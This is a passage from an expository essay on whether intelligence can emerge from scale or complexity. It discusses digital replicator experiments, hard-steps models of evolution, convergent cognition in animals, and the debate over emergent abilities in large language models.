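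Interaction still beat untuned randomness by a factor of about six, and the researchers had to know something about replicators to choose the better mixtures. But interaction did worse than random sampling from those mixtures, so it is not a powerful way to search for programs. Knierim and colleagues also say this, and they don't regard interaction as a good model of how organisms recombine their genes. Interaction mattered most after the first replicator appeared, because a program can't spread without interacting with others.

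### The language in which nothing happened

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is not positive. SUBLEQ is universal, like Wolfram's rule 110. Yet after billions of executions the soup was still almost completely random. When the researchers planted a replicator, it often took over quickly, so the language could support replicators even though none arose on their own.

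Length is probably part of the reason. The shortest replicator the team could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. They invented a variant of the language that needed only 25, but no replicators appeared there either. In a version of Forth, another simple language, a trivial replicator needs only one byte, and nearly every soup changed over within 1,000 epochs. The chance that random bytes form a particular sequence is 1 in 256 for one byte, about 1 in 10^60 for 25 and about 1 in 10^144 for 60. The odds improve if many different sequences work, and the team doubts that length is the only factor. But the pattern fits the earlier counting argument that random search finds only short targets.

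These soups are a useful test of the sufficiency claim. The SUBLEQ soup had many interacting parts, a universal language and plenty of time, but it did not produce even programs that copy themselves.

The successes also depended on the host system. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) observes that replicators of this kind mostly copy a description, while the host system does the constructing. A bacterium has to build the machinery that reads its genes, whereas a BFF program is given a processor. The soup also runs every program and lets it overwrite its partner. Ordinary operating systems stop programs from writing to each other's memory, and computers do not normally run data just because it has arrived. The 40 per cent figure is therefore very weak evidence of how likely a replicator is to appear on the internet.

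### Replicators that solve problems

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could evolve to solve problems as well as copy themselves. The researchers started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They divided the programs into 32 groups and assigned each group a polynomial, a formula built from powers of x. A program that gave the right answer for three random values of x became much more likely to interact with another program. The researchers did not copy successful programs, so a program could spread only if it also contained code for copying itself.

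Both abilities appeared. The earliest successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying code, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later replicators used the Z80's block-copy instruction and needed only a few bytes for copying. This left room for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems rose again.

The researchers had made slow solutions less rewarding. In a minority of runs, the programs unexpectedly evolved to stop early during the test but not during interactions. This was possible because the test placed the value of x in a part of the processor that otherwise always held zero.

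In the same experiment, a moderate amount of connection between different groups helped much more than size did. Completely separate groups solved nothing harder than linear formulas. When 5 per cent of pairings could reach across the whole population, the groups solved quadratic and cubic ones, because solutions to easy problems spread to groups with harder problems and served as starting points. At 50 per cent, performance on the harder problems got worse again. When the entire population worked on one problem at a time, with 32 times as many programs on each, it solved at most 15 of the simplest problems.

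Only the replication was spontaneous, though, since the researchers chose the problems and rewarded the answers. In a version where the system did the copying, the programs solved more of the hard problems because they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic.

### Can random networks learn?

Learning might not need replicators. The biologist Michael Levin's group at Tufts University looks for it in models of gene networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. One test resembles Pavlov's experiment with dogs. The researchers start with a network that responds to one stimulus ("food") but not to another ("bell"). They present both together, then present the bell alone to see whether the network now responds to it.

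A network can pass this test even if its links never change. Suppose gene M switches on when food and bell arrive together, and then stays on. Gene R, the response, switches on if food arrives, or if the bell arrives while M is on. The bell alone therefore produces the response only after it has been paired with food.

*Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, from Levin's group, examined whether such abilities belong to networks in general or come from evolution. The researchers created 500 random networks of ten nodes, the average size of their biological models, with similar numbers and patterns of links. They then compared how often each kind of memory occurred in the random and biological networks. The frequencies differed, which suggests that selection contributed something that random wiring with the same broad structure does not.

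In the two-gene example, the chance that a random network learns the association can be calculated exactly. Each gene's next state depends on food, bell and M, which have eight combinations, so two genes need a table with 16 entries. If both genes start in the off state, 12 of those entries must have particular values for lasting conditioning to work. Filling the table by coin flips therefore produces a network that learns the association once in 2^12, or 4,096, tries. This figure does not apply to real gene networks, which differ from the toy model in almost every respect. But it shows that the simplest kind of learning can arise without selection at a rate that is low, though far higher than the 10^-301 of the earlier counting argument.

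A sceptic will object that this uses the word "learning" very generously. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* describes cellular memory as a continued response to a temporary stimulus. By that standard, a light switch has memory, since it stays on after you let go. Conditioning requires more, but the two-gene network achieves it with what amounts to one switch, and it can learn only the association that its wiring already allows.

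Psychologists apply the same kind of test to animals. They say a sea slug has learned if a past pairing of stimuli changes its response, whatever its cells are made of. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* similarly treats network computation as independent of the material, and places gene networks alongside artificial neural networks. That is a good reason to call the result learning, but not to call the network intelligent, because a fixed circuit that can acquire one association has no way to deal with a new kind of situation.

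### Why the novelty runs out

Almost everything interesting in Tierra happened early. In the longest runs, programs stayed close to 80 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to 400 to 800 instructions within a couple of million steps, and were still near that range when the runs ended. Ray later wrote that after a rich period Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". Even before this stasis, individual replicators generally did not become more complex.

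Perhaps the programs ran out of useful ways to change. Tierra offers only processor time and memory to compete for. Once a program copies itself efficiently and can withstand its neighbours, few changes improve it, and extra code slows it down. Network Tierra was meant to solve this with a more varied environment, but programs did well enough there by migrating at random.

Lack of scale is another possible explanation. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray thought that digital evolution had certainly not yet had enough time and space. But in *Evolution of Complexity* he was sure that just enlarging the original Tierra would not end the stasis. The polynomial experiment supports him, since a population 32 times as large got stuck where smaller, connected ones made progress. The difficulty was that a cubic formula needs several pieces of code that are of little use until they work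 together. Rewarding nearly correct answers made no significant difference, but useful intermediate problems did. Most digital worlds contain few such problems.

The programs may also be too constrained to become more complex. Cicala and colleagues say the 32-byte limit and the lack of any way to cooperate on a problem both restricted what their programs could do. On Earth, much of the increase in complexity followed changes in what counted as an individual, such as the move from single cells to multicellular bodies. Ray considered that move the most productive, so he gave Network Tierra an ancestor with two cell types instead of waiting for one to evolve.

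The least hopeful possibility is that computer code is a worse medium for evolution than chemistry. Ordinary machine code is brittle, and even Tierra's more forgiving language may allow fewer useful changes than proteins do. Ray left this open. These explanations could all be true. If an experiment kept producing more complex programs after one of these limits was removed, that would be good evidence about which matters most.

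### From a replicator to a problem-solver

A BFF replicator only copies bytes into a neighbouring program that is always the same distance away, and about one random program in 29 million can do this. A program that computes a cubic formula is much more impressive, but the researchers checked it on only 16 values of x. If they changed the formula, the program would keep giving the old answers until mutation and selection produced a replacement. Neither program can reach goals in new situations, even in a small way.

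The programs in these experiments also contain little information. Ray estimated, around the turn of the century, that evolving digital organisms had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. The 32-byte programs of 2026 hold 256 bits. The Slammer worm had about 3,000, all written by a person. The human genome has room for about six billion, though much of it may do nothing. Digital evolution has not yet produced anything as long as an ordinary phone app, but nobody knows how many bits general intelligence requires, so these figures don't show how much further evolution would have to go.

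There is also no visible path of small steps from a replicator to intelligence. A replicator would need to gain senses, a memory that grows, and a way to learn within its own lifetime. Each of these would have to help it produce more copies soon enough to make up for the space it took up. In Network Tierra, the programs started with a working sense, but their descendants usually lost it.

Ray thought digital evolution might come within a few orders of magnitude of biological evolution or fall ten orders short, and he saw no evidence to favour either outcome. Evolution was the only process he considered proven to generate complexity comparable to the human mind's, and he pointed out that the proof comes from organic life.

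## What does the evolution of intelligence on Earth tell us?

Human intelligence is the only known case of general intelligence arising without a designer. Four billion years ago Earth had nothing more capable than single cells, and natural selection eventually turned some of their descendants into people. This proves the possibility claim for at least one kind of system, a planet with life on it. The fact that intelligence arose on the only living planet we know of is much weaker evidence for the likelihood claim than it seems, because we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence arose even if such planets were very rare.

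### Why our own existence proves so little

Imagine two galaxies, each with a million planets that have life. Intelligence evolves on 900,000 of them in the first galaxy and on only one in the second. People in either galaxy would find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. If they don't know which galaxy they live in, this finding should not change how likely they think it is that they are in the first or the second.

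They would learn far more by sending a probe to a planet chosen at random. If the probe found an intelligent species, the odds would shift by a factor of 900,000 in favour of the first galaxy.

Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) used it to examine the argument that engineers should be able to build a mind because unguided evolution produced one. They point out that even if evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation that evolved would find that it had happened on its own planet.

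Some philosophers think our existence is informative after all. According to the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. The first galaxy has 900,000 times as many civilisations, so the assumption favours it by 900,000 to 1. But Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption can overwhelm almost any evidence. Someone who gave even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. This leaves the odds between the two galaxies unchanged.

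The dispute is unresolved. If self-sampling is right, estimating how likely intelligence was to evolve requires facts about Earth's history that our existence doesn't guarantee, such as when the important changes happened and whether any happened more than once.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from how late humans appeared that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, on average, than a star's lifetime allows. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the pace of evolution on biology, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer, most living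 planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it near the end of the time available, as on Earth.

Evolution may have had to get through several "hard steps", which Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines as essential steps that would probably not happen in the time available. By analogy, you would probably throw two sixes in a row if you had hundreds of throws of a die, but with only a dozen throws the chance is about one in four.

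Suppose step i happens at an average rate of λᵢ per billion years, and the rate is so low that the chance of it happening within T billion years is about λᵢT. If n such steps must happen in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all is about

λ₁λ₂…λₙ Tⁿ / n!.

The formula divides by n! because n events can occur in n! different orders and only one is right. The chance grows as Tⁿ, so doubling the time available doubles the chance of completing one hard step but multiplies the chance of completing five by 32.

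Now consider only the planets that succeed. The share of them that had already finished by some earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ, and the rates have cancelled out. With one step, the finishing times are spread evenly over the whole period. With five, half the successes come in the last 13 per cent of it. The average time left over is

T/(n + 1).

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has 1 billion left, then 5.5/(n + 1) = 1 and n is 4.5. Four hard steps would leave 1.1 billion years on average, and five would leave about 0.9 billion.

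This estimate of the number of hard steps is rough and based on a single planet. With only one hard step, 18 per cent of the planets where intelligence evolves would have a billion habitable years or less left when it appeared. With twelve, 9 per cent would have a billion or more left. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when he thought Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. He settled on five or six after climate research reduced that figure to about one billion years.

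The model also implies that hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced. Carter's candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria (about 3.5 billion years ago), cells with nuclei (perhaps 2.5 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion), large animals (0.6 billion) and human civilisation. The gaps between the dated steps range from 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, which fits fairly well, though it is usually possible to pick evenly spaced events from a long history.

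When the steps are evenly spaced, it is hard to tell how improbable each one was. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagined people with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Hardly anyone opens all five in time, but those who do typically spend 15 to 20 minutes on each of the three hardest locks, although one is a hundred times harder than another. Replacing the hardest with a lock that takes a million years on average would barely change these times. Similarly, a step that took a billion years on Earth might normally take ten billion years, or so long that it would almost never happen anywhere.

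### How improbable were the steps?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate the rates of four transitions: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each transition, they first gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of expected time, from about as long as a bacterium takes to divide up to 10^19 years. They then updated these weights using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that observers like us can exist only where all four transitions happened while the planet was still habitable.

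Rates that gave intelligence at least a 1 per cent chance of evolving within Earth's habitable lifetime had 18 per cent of the weight before the update and 0.03 per cent after it.

The dates are good evidence against fast rates, because transitions that usually happened quickly would have happened sooner on Earth. But they fit an expected time of 10^19 years about as well as one of 100 billion years, so the result depends heavily on the longest expected time the researchers allowed at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, and calculate that in a version with three transitions, the limit would have to be as low as 40 billion years for even a tenth of the probability to fall on a better than one-in-ten chance of intelligence. They consider such a limit unreasonable given how little anyone knows about, for example, how life began. That may be true, but it means the case for intelligence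 being astronomically rare rests largely on our ignorance. The dates more directly support the modest conclusion that intelligence does not usually evolve quickly.

Astronomers could test one of the model's predictions. A typical red dwarf, a small dim star, lasts about a trillion years. If its planets were as suitable for complex life as Earth, the extra time would make completing several hard steps between 10^4 and 10^10 times more likely there, and we should expect to find ourselves orbiting a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something, such as stellar flares, makes those planets unsuitable for complex life.

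### Were the steps hard at all?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. It examines how life and Earth's surface changed together, and offers other reasons why each proposed step seems to have happened only once and why humans came so late.

An evolutionary step can look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, descend from a bacterium that a larger cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately acquired a photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and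 colleagues argue that if it had lived and died out a billion years ago, no palaeontologist would recognise it as a second case.

The first success can also prevent later ones. A new kind of organism may use up resources that later ones would need, or it may change the planet. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and photosynthesis later added it, so life could hardly begin again in the same way today.

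Low oxygen might also explain why humans appeared so late. People can live permanently only where the air has at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Oxygen settled near its present level around 400 million years ago, so Earth has been reliably habitable for humans for only about the last 9 per cent of its history.

Carter had already answered this objection by noting that the oxygen was itself a product of life, so a hard step could still explain the delay. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis existed, an oxygen-rich atmosphere may have been only a matter of time. They concede that if such an atmosphere was unlikely, some hard steps remain, though these would be geological. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen levels were high, and intelligence could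 not evolve before land vertebrates. Fast rates became more plausible, but there was still a probability of more than 60 per cent that the chance of intelligence was below one in 10^12. The 60 per cent figure again depends on how slow they allowed the transitions to be.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, but they suggest testing their view by checking the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If they are right, most Earth-like planets that are old enough should have plenty of oxygen, whereas oxygen-rich planets should be rare if photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was a hard step.

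### Crows, octopuses and one technological species

The other useful evidence is how often intelligence evolved. Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were rerun, chance would take it elsewhere and humans would probably not appear. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution is "remarkably predictable" because of convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fish in extreme environments, reports that he has compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. The study finds plenty of evidence for both chance and repetition, and suggests asking under what conditions evolution repeats itself.

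Complex cognition seems to have evolved several times. The ancestors of crows and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, yet *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time perception, reports that crows and great apes can both plan flexibly and remember particular past events. Cuttlefish can remember where and in what circumstances they learned something, although their ancestors separated from ours more than 550 million years ago and they have no hippocampus, a brain structure important for such memories in mammals. Because cuttlefish and their relatives are not very social, *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* concludes that learning and memory can evolve without a complicated social life.

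It is less clear that these animals have general intelligence. Researchers have often tested crows and jays on things their species already does in the wild, such as using tools or hiding food. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* raises the possibility that many of their abilities are separate adaptations. Intelligence requires coping with new problems, which an animal with many special skills may still be unable to do. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* also questions the common assumption that distant lineages evolved the same general abilities.

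In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) argues that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence, which he defines as the ability to build a radio telescope. The astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan had pointed to fossils showing that brains grew larger relative to bodies over 200 million years. Lineweaver replies that we notice this trend only because we have large brains. An elephant could trace its ancestors' noses and find an equally impressive trend towards trunks. Most lineages that branched off from ours kept about the same relative brain size afterwards.

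Lineweaver gives two answers to the exceptions, dolphins and birds. First, the last common ancestor of dolphins and humans, about 85 million years ago, already had a head, a small brain and the genes that control brain growth, so neither lineage had to evolve these from scratch. Second, dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years but have not built telescopes.

The second answer is weaker than the first, because dolphins' lack of a telescope may have little to do with their brains. They have no hands and live underwater, as Lineweaver himself notes, and humans had no telescopes either for nearly all of their history. Conway Morris and Lineweaver could both be right if complex cognition evolves fairly readily but technological civilisation does not.

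### What repeated evolution can rule out

Shulman and Bostrom explain why convergent evolution is better evidence than our own existence. Intelligence had to evolve among our ancestors for us to be here, but it did not have to evolve among the ancestors of crows or octopuses. If getting from a simple nervous system to complex cognition took a one-in-a-million accident, we would expect to find complex cognition only in our own lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants all developed learning, memory and tool use from such a starting point, so this step was probably not extremely difficult.

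In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three ways to explain these cases:

- human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve once nervous systems exist;
- getting from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee to that of a human is a hard step;
- the worm's nervous system was unusually easy to build on, and we see such a lucky ancestor because observers don't evolve without one.

Eyes show how the third could be true. They evolved separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. The worm may have passed on something equally useful for building brains.

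The timing of evolution limits the second explanation but does not rule it out. Hard steps should be spread over billions of years, so it would be surprising if more than one had happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The lack of another species as intelligent as ours is also weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because humans may have prevented one from evolving or helped drive close relatives such as the Neanderthals to extinction.

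The difficulty of evolving intelligence could stay hidden in two other ways. A crow's brain might work on principles that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as the methods of a chess program that beats every human may be useless for anything else. On most planets, an easy but limited kind of nervous system might also evolve first and prevent a better one from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but on the planets where it did evolve, the dates would look much as they do on Earth. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* raises a similar possibility for the genetic code.

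### Complex systems that stayed unintelligent

Evolution has also produced a huge number of complex living things that are not very intelligent. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whom Lineweaver quotes, pointed out that bacteria, fungi and plants never developed high intelligence. Among at least 28 major groups of animals, he thought it had evolved only in the one that includes vertebrates, and perhaps in octopuses and their relatives. Sagan replied that bacteria did become intelligent, because they were our ancestors. Lineweaver answered that the other bacterial lineages have evolved for some three billion years since then and are still not intelligent.

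Ecosystems, Pigliucci's counterexample, are a closer comparison with the internet. Forests have existed for more than 350 million years, but as far as anyone can tell, none has pursued a goal of its own, although some of the animals living in them have.

Forests, like the internet, have no offspring to inherit their connections, so they lack the selection process that Carroll found missing from the internet. Animals do have offspring, and over many generations selection acted on the whole network of nerve cells through the animal's behavior. An ant colony also fits this explanation, since colonies produce new colonies and a colony can choose a good nest site even when few of its ants have compared it with the alternatives.

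Even selection for behaviour often doesn't favour intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and that learning is worth little to an animal that will probably be eaten soon. Much of evolution also involved other things, such as the ongoing contest between parasites and immune systems.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that Earth's animals have about 10^25 nerve cells at any one time. Simulating that many through a billion years of evolution in a one-year computer run would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could perform 10^16. They expect that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, perhaps by selecting directly for intelligence, but they could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. A network that nobody was steering would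 not get that reduction.

None of these estimates gives the probability that intelligence will emerge on the internet. Mills and colleagues' view that intelligence is a likely result on planets like Earth, if correct, applies to organisms that reproduce, inherit brains, and survive or die depending on their behavior. If intelligence is instead extremely rare, as Carter argues, the rarity may come from steps such as the origin of life or of cells with nuclei, which a network of computers does not have to repeat.

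## Do large AI models show that size brings intelligence?

Evolution took billions of years to produce a general problem-solver, while AI companies have built programs with a wide range of abilities in little more than a decade, largely by making one kind of network bigger. Large AI models therefore seem the most likely examples of intelligence produced by adding parts, if there are any.

A large language model is a network of simple calculating units, and its parameters are the adjustable strengths of the connections between them. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The error, or loss, is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0 if p is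 1, and 0.69 if p is one half.

A language model's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves in which this pattern holds over more than seven orders of magnitude. During this scaling, models also gained abilities that nobody programmed individually. Large models can now reason through several steps, translate after seeing a few examples and carry out specialised coding tasks (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

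### The claim of sudden jumps

Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Three-digit addition is a well-known example. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On a test covering 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

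The best example for the view that size is what matters is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested a different one. The version of Google's later model PaLM with 540 billion parameters beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3.

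But Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, which was nearly three times as large and had used more computing power, did not. The researchers suggest that better training data and some differences in design may explain this. The size at which an ability appears is therefore not fixed, unlike the critical mass of uranium in a given shape.

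### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. Suppose also that the loss per step halves each time the model becomes ten times larger. The chance that one step is right is e^(−loss), so if mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is e^(−10 × loss).

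| Parameters | Loss per step | One step right | Average number of wrong steps | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily from the first row to the last. But on a test of 50 problems, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next would probably score zero or one. Both would look incapable, so the ability would seem to appear at around 10 billion parameters.

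Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3's multiplication and addition. Performance improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined the jumps other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of those jumps appeared under two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that bigger models do perform better, but that he saw no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

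The smoother scores also have problems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that counting wrong digits rewards answers that look like the right one, even if they aren't close in value. If the right answer is 4,236, then 4,237 and 9,236 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. If there are four options and the correct ones are evenly distributed, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average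 of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75, which is half as much, although neither model does better than chance at picking the right answer. A smooth improvement in the score can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to do better than chance.

Whether ability rises suddenly or gradually with size, larger models can do things that smaller ones can't do reliably. But the scoring argument weakens the chain-reaction analogy on which Clarke's story relied. If ability grows gradually, there is no particular size at which we should expect a network to become intelligent.

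### Size changes the odds

Later experiments suggest that some jumps are real but that chance determines the model size at which they occur. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random choices made during training, such as the starting values of their parameters. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

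As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose it is 30 per cent at one size and 70 per cent at the next. Large models are so expensive that researchers usually train only one of each size. A researcher who does this will often see a failure followed by a success and report a jump. The models still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so the scoring method didn't cause the split.

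They also found that models with only one layer of processing never managed the longer sums, however wide that layer was. Adding parts helped only when the model's structure could carry out the calculation.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of research models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. They compared five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

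Within a single training run, the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero for a long time and then rose sharply. The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier word affects the prediction of the next. To predict the next number in a repeated sequence, for example, the model must find where the current number last appeared and copy the number that followed. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred the new patterns to a copy of the model saved just before the jump, it immediately gained most of the ability.

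*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an ability can also appear suddenly even though the mechanism behind it developed gradually. So neither side in the original dispute was entirely right. Average performance improves smoothly, but some individual abilities appear abruptly, and a larger model is more likely to acquire them if someone trains it.

### Capability and intelligence

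Krakauer and his co-authors think that the argument about jumps misses the more important question, which is whether the models have gained intelligence or only capabilities. They associate emergence with the phrase "more is different" and intelligence with "less is more". A calculator has many capabilities and beats any human at arithmetic, but it can't work out that a method for one problem might, with a small change, solve another. A mathematician may calculate badly and still explain a great deal with a few ideas. For example, the inverse-square law, by which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, applies to gravity, electric charge and sound, so someone who understands it in one field can apply it to the others.

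On this view, language models show emergent capability at best. Even that claim would require evidence from inside the network that it has formed simpler concepts and uses them. A model trained only on lists of Othello moves seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board, which researchers took as such evidence. But another study concluded that the model relied on a large collection of rules of thumb.

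This standard is stricter than Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence because it also requires efficiency. A system that solves unfamiliar problems inefficiently would fail the "less is more" test but still be intelligent in the sense that matters for the internet, where an inefficient intelligence would be no less surprising than an efficient one.

Their doubt about novelty is harder to dismiss. Companies train models on so much text, and usually reveal so little about it, that a problem the examiner thinks is new may have been in the training data. Some abilities that researchers called emergent later turned out not to generalise well. However, models trained on language have predicted how numerical systems will change over time without further training for the purpose, which is evidence that they can handle new problems.

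Krakauer and colleagues make another distinction that bears on whether a network could become intelligent just by growing. The voltage of quartz comes from simple atoms following simple rules, and it appears whenever the atoms are assembled in the right way. The abilities of a language model come from information that training extracts from an enormous body of human writing. They call the second process "knowledge-in" emergence and note that the more the text already contains, the less surprising the resulting abilities are.

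### The same network before and after training

A comparison between two models of equal size shows how much depends on training. Before training, a model's parameters are random numbers, and its predictions are close to an even spread over the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 words, each gets a probability of 1 in 50,000, so the loss is

−ln(1/50,000) = ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats per word.

Suppose training brings the loss down to 3 nats, roughly what a small model from around 2019 achieves on ordinary web text. The typical probability of the right word is then e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. That is about 2,500 times higher than 1 in 50,000, and it is enough for the model to produce readable sentences instead of random words.

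The two networks have the same number of parts and the same wiring diagram. They differ only in the strengths of their connections, which came from an objective (predict the next word) and a learning rule that people chose. For every parameter, the rule calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. A model with a billion parameters might be trained on 20 billion words in this way.

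Formal complexity doesn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one either. An untrained network whose parameters came from a random physical source has very high Kolmogorov complexity, and training might lower it. If complexity were enough for intelligence, the untrained network should be at least as intelligent as the trained one, but it can't complete a sentence.

Supporters of the network idea could answer that developers trained the models for a narrow objective, predicting the next word, and the models learned arithmetic, translation and coding as well. This is a fair point, and probably the most encouraging one for anyone who expects intelligence to emerge. Broad ability can be a by-product of a simple goal if the training data is rich enough. But training still requires a goal and a process that keeps adjusting billions of connections to serve it. Companies then usually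 train the models further to follow instructions and do particular kinds of work well, and some researchers attribute much of the apparent emergence to that later stage.

### Is exposure to complexity enough?

An experiment at Yale and other universities seems at first to connect complexity with intelligence more directly. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained language models on patterns that contain no human knowledge, generated by a selection of Wolfram's 256 rules for rows of black and white cells. Each model trained on the output of a single rule, in blocks 100 cells wide and 60 steps long, and learned to predict the row either one or five steps ahead.

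The researchers then froze each model's inner layers and trained only its input and output layers on new tasks. The first two tasks were an easy set of puzzles, in which squares changed colour in a fixed order, and a harder set, in which shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time. The third was to predict the next move in chess games between strong players. The researchers later added Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. They measured the complexity of each rule's output mainly by the Lempel-Ziv method, which counts the different segments in a sequence. Patterns that are harder to compress score higher.

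| Task | What the researchers measured | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | Speed of reaching 80 per cent accuracy | 0.73 |
| Hard puzzles | Speed of reaching 80 per cent accuracy | 0.39 |
| Chess moves | Final accuracy | 0.44 |
| Nim | Speed of reaching 20 per cent accuracy | 0.63 |

Models trained on complex patterns generally did better than those trained on uniform or repetitive ones. But more complexity didn't always help. Models trained on some chaotic rules, such as 105 and 150, did poorly on the hard puzzles and at chess, perhaps because the rules' output is too close to noise. The best results tended to come from rules between order and chaos.

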